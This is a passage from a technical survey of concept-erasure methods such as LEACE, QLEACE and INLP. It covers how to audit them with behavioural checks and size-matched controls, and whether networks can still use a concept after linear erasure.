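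LEACE raised the MDL by 19% for the feedforward network and 17% for LeNet, but by 2% for ConvNeXt, which is within the variation between runs. The claim that LEACE "consistently slows learning" therefore fits the main experiments but slightly overstates these results. QLEACE is meant to remove information, but it failed badly on ConvNeXt, cutting the MDL to a third of its original value.

On images without the rescaling, ALF-QLEACE usually hindered learning less than LEACE did, even though it applies LEACE first. The researchers suspected that removing the directions of highest variance acts like data augmentation and makes the rest easier to learn, but the rescaling experiment meant to test this gave ambiguous results. They advise caution with quadratic erasers and consider LEACE a reliable way to make a feature harder to learn.

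An audit should check whether a network ends with a lower loss on the edited data than on the original. A lower loss is a sign that the eraser has added information about the concept, which a linear or quadratic probe would not reveal. The test is worth running whenever the eraser uses labels and somebody will train on its output. It can be skipped for a label-free LEACE eraser in front of a frozen model.

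### Checking what the model does

Erasure is often meant to change what a model does, which probes don't measure. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés, which may represent an applicant's gender even if the score it gives doesn't depend on gender. A direct way to test whether the score depends on gender is to change only the gender in the résumé and see whether the score changes.

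A behavioural check needs three measurements, and it is best to fix the expected results beforehand:

1. The behaviour that depends on the concept, with and without the eraser.
2. The same behaviour under a control edit that is as large as the real one. Removing the same number of random directions is usually too weak a control, so the mean squared distance should match as well.
3. Abilities that should survive, such as predicting profession after the removal of gender.

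*A Rank-One Bypass of Fixed Linear Erasure* uses controls to test whether a frozen erasure layer protects a model against fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a single block before the layer for ten steps brought the model to 91.7% accuracy on the erased target. This figure alone doesn't show whether the layer slowed the recovery. But an undefended model and a model with a random edit of the same rank learned as fast as the model with the erasure layer, to within a margin of 0.05 fixed in advance, so the erasure gave no measurable protection.

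*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) defines two scores for the first and third measurements. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target concept in the representation, and selectivity is how well it leaves other concepts alone. Their harmonic mean, called reliability, is low if either is low. In a model's final layer, INLP scored 0.33 on completeness and 0.78 on selectivity, and RLACE scored 0.30 and 0.78. The best method was AlterRep, which had perfect completeness. It pushes the vector towards a different value of the concept instead of removing the concept. Making any intervention stronger eventually reduced its selectivity, so results at a single strength can be misleading. The study did not test LEACE.

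A model's behaviour can also stay the same when probe accuracy falls. *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, a small project from Brown University's Lunar Lab, applied INLP to an image model trained on synthetic pictures with independent layouts, shapes and strokes. Probe accuracy fell, but the model still classified accurately. The evidence is weak because INLP removed only one direction, and erasing a concept with three values requires removing two. Still, an audit that used only the probe would have missed the problem.

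### Do networks use what linear erasure leaves behind?

After erasure, a small neural network still recovers gender from the biography representations with 98.6% accuracy, so the information is still there. The model's remaining layers are also neural networks and might be able to recover it too. But the presence of a concept doesn't show that the model uses it. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums of its input, so linear erasure may remove the part the model uses.

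The evidence is mixed on whether networks can still use a concept after linear erasure. Removing fine part-of-speech tags with LEACE reduced BERT's accuracy by 23 points, and a model that could recover the tags equally well from nonlinear traces would have lost little. The slower learning in Quirke and Belrose's experiments is also consistent with the idea that networks rely on linear information when it is available. However, Fel and colleagues found that the erased concept became linearly readable again within two layers of their vision model, and Zhang and colleagues had seen the same after a single attention step in AION-1.

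Whether LEACE's erasure is enough depends on what reads the edited vectors. If someone else can train on them, a nonlinear network will find any information about the concept that remains. If a single linear layer reads them, the erasure holds for average loss, because LEACE's theorem covers that layer. If many layers follow one eraser, the concept may become readable again, but that doesn't prove that the model relies on it.

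One could decide the last case by applying LEACE, then also removing the differences between the class covariances, and checking whether this second edit changes the model's behaviour more than a control edit of the same size does. Little such work exists. A reader who commented on the d_model post tried something close to this with ESM-2, a protein language model. After an edit that removed the difference in means between two kinds of local protein structure, a second edit aimed at the shapes of the classes lowered the likelihood of the correct amino acid by 2%. The effect is small, and the comment mentions no control. Most nonlinear erasers have so far been tested only on probes and newly trained classifiers. Obliviator also can't simply be inserted into a running model, because its output may have a different number of dimensions from its input.

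If the model's behaviour does not change after erasure, the model may never have used the concept, or it may have recovered the concept from nonlinear traces. Linear probes on the layers after the eraser help to distinguish these explanations. If the probes cannot detect the concept at any later layer, the first explanation becomes more likely. If they do, the next step is to erase the concept at every layer and measure the behaviour again.
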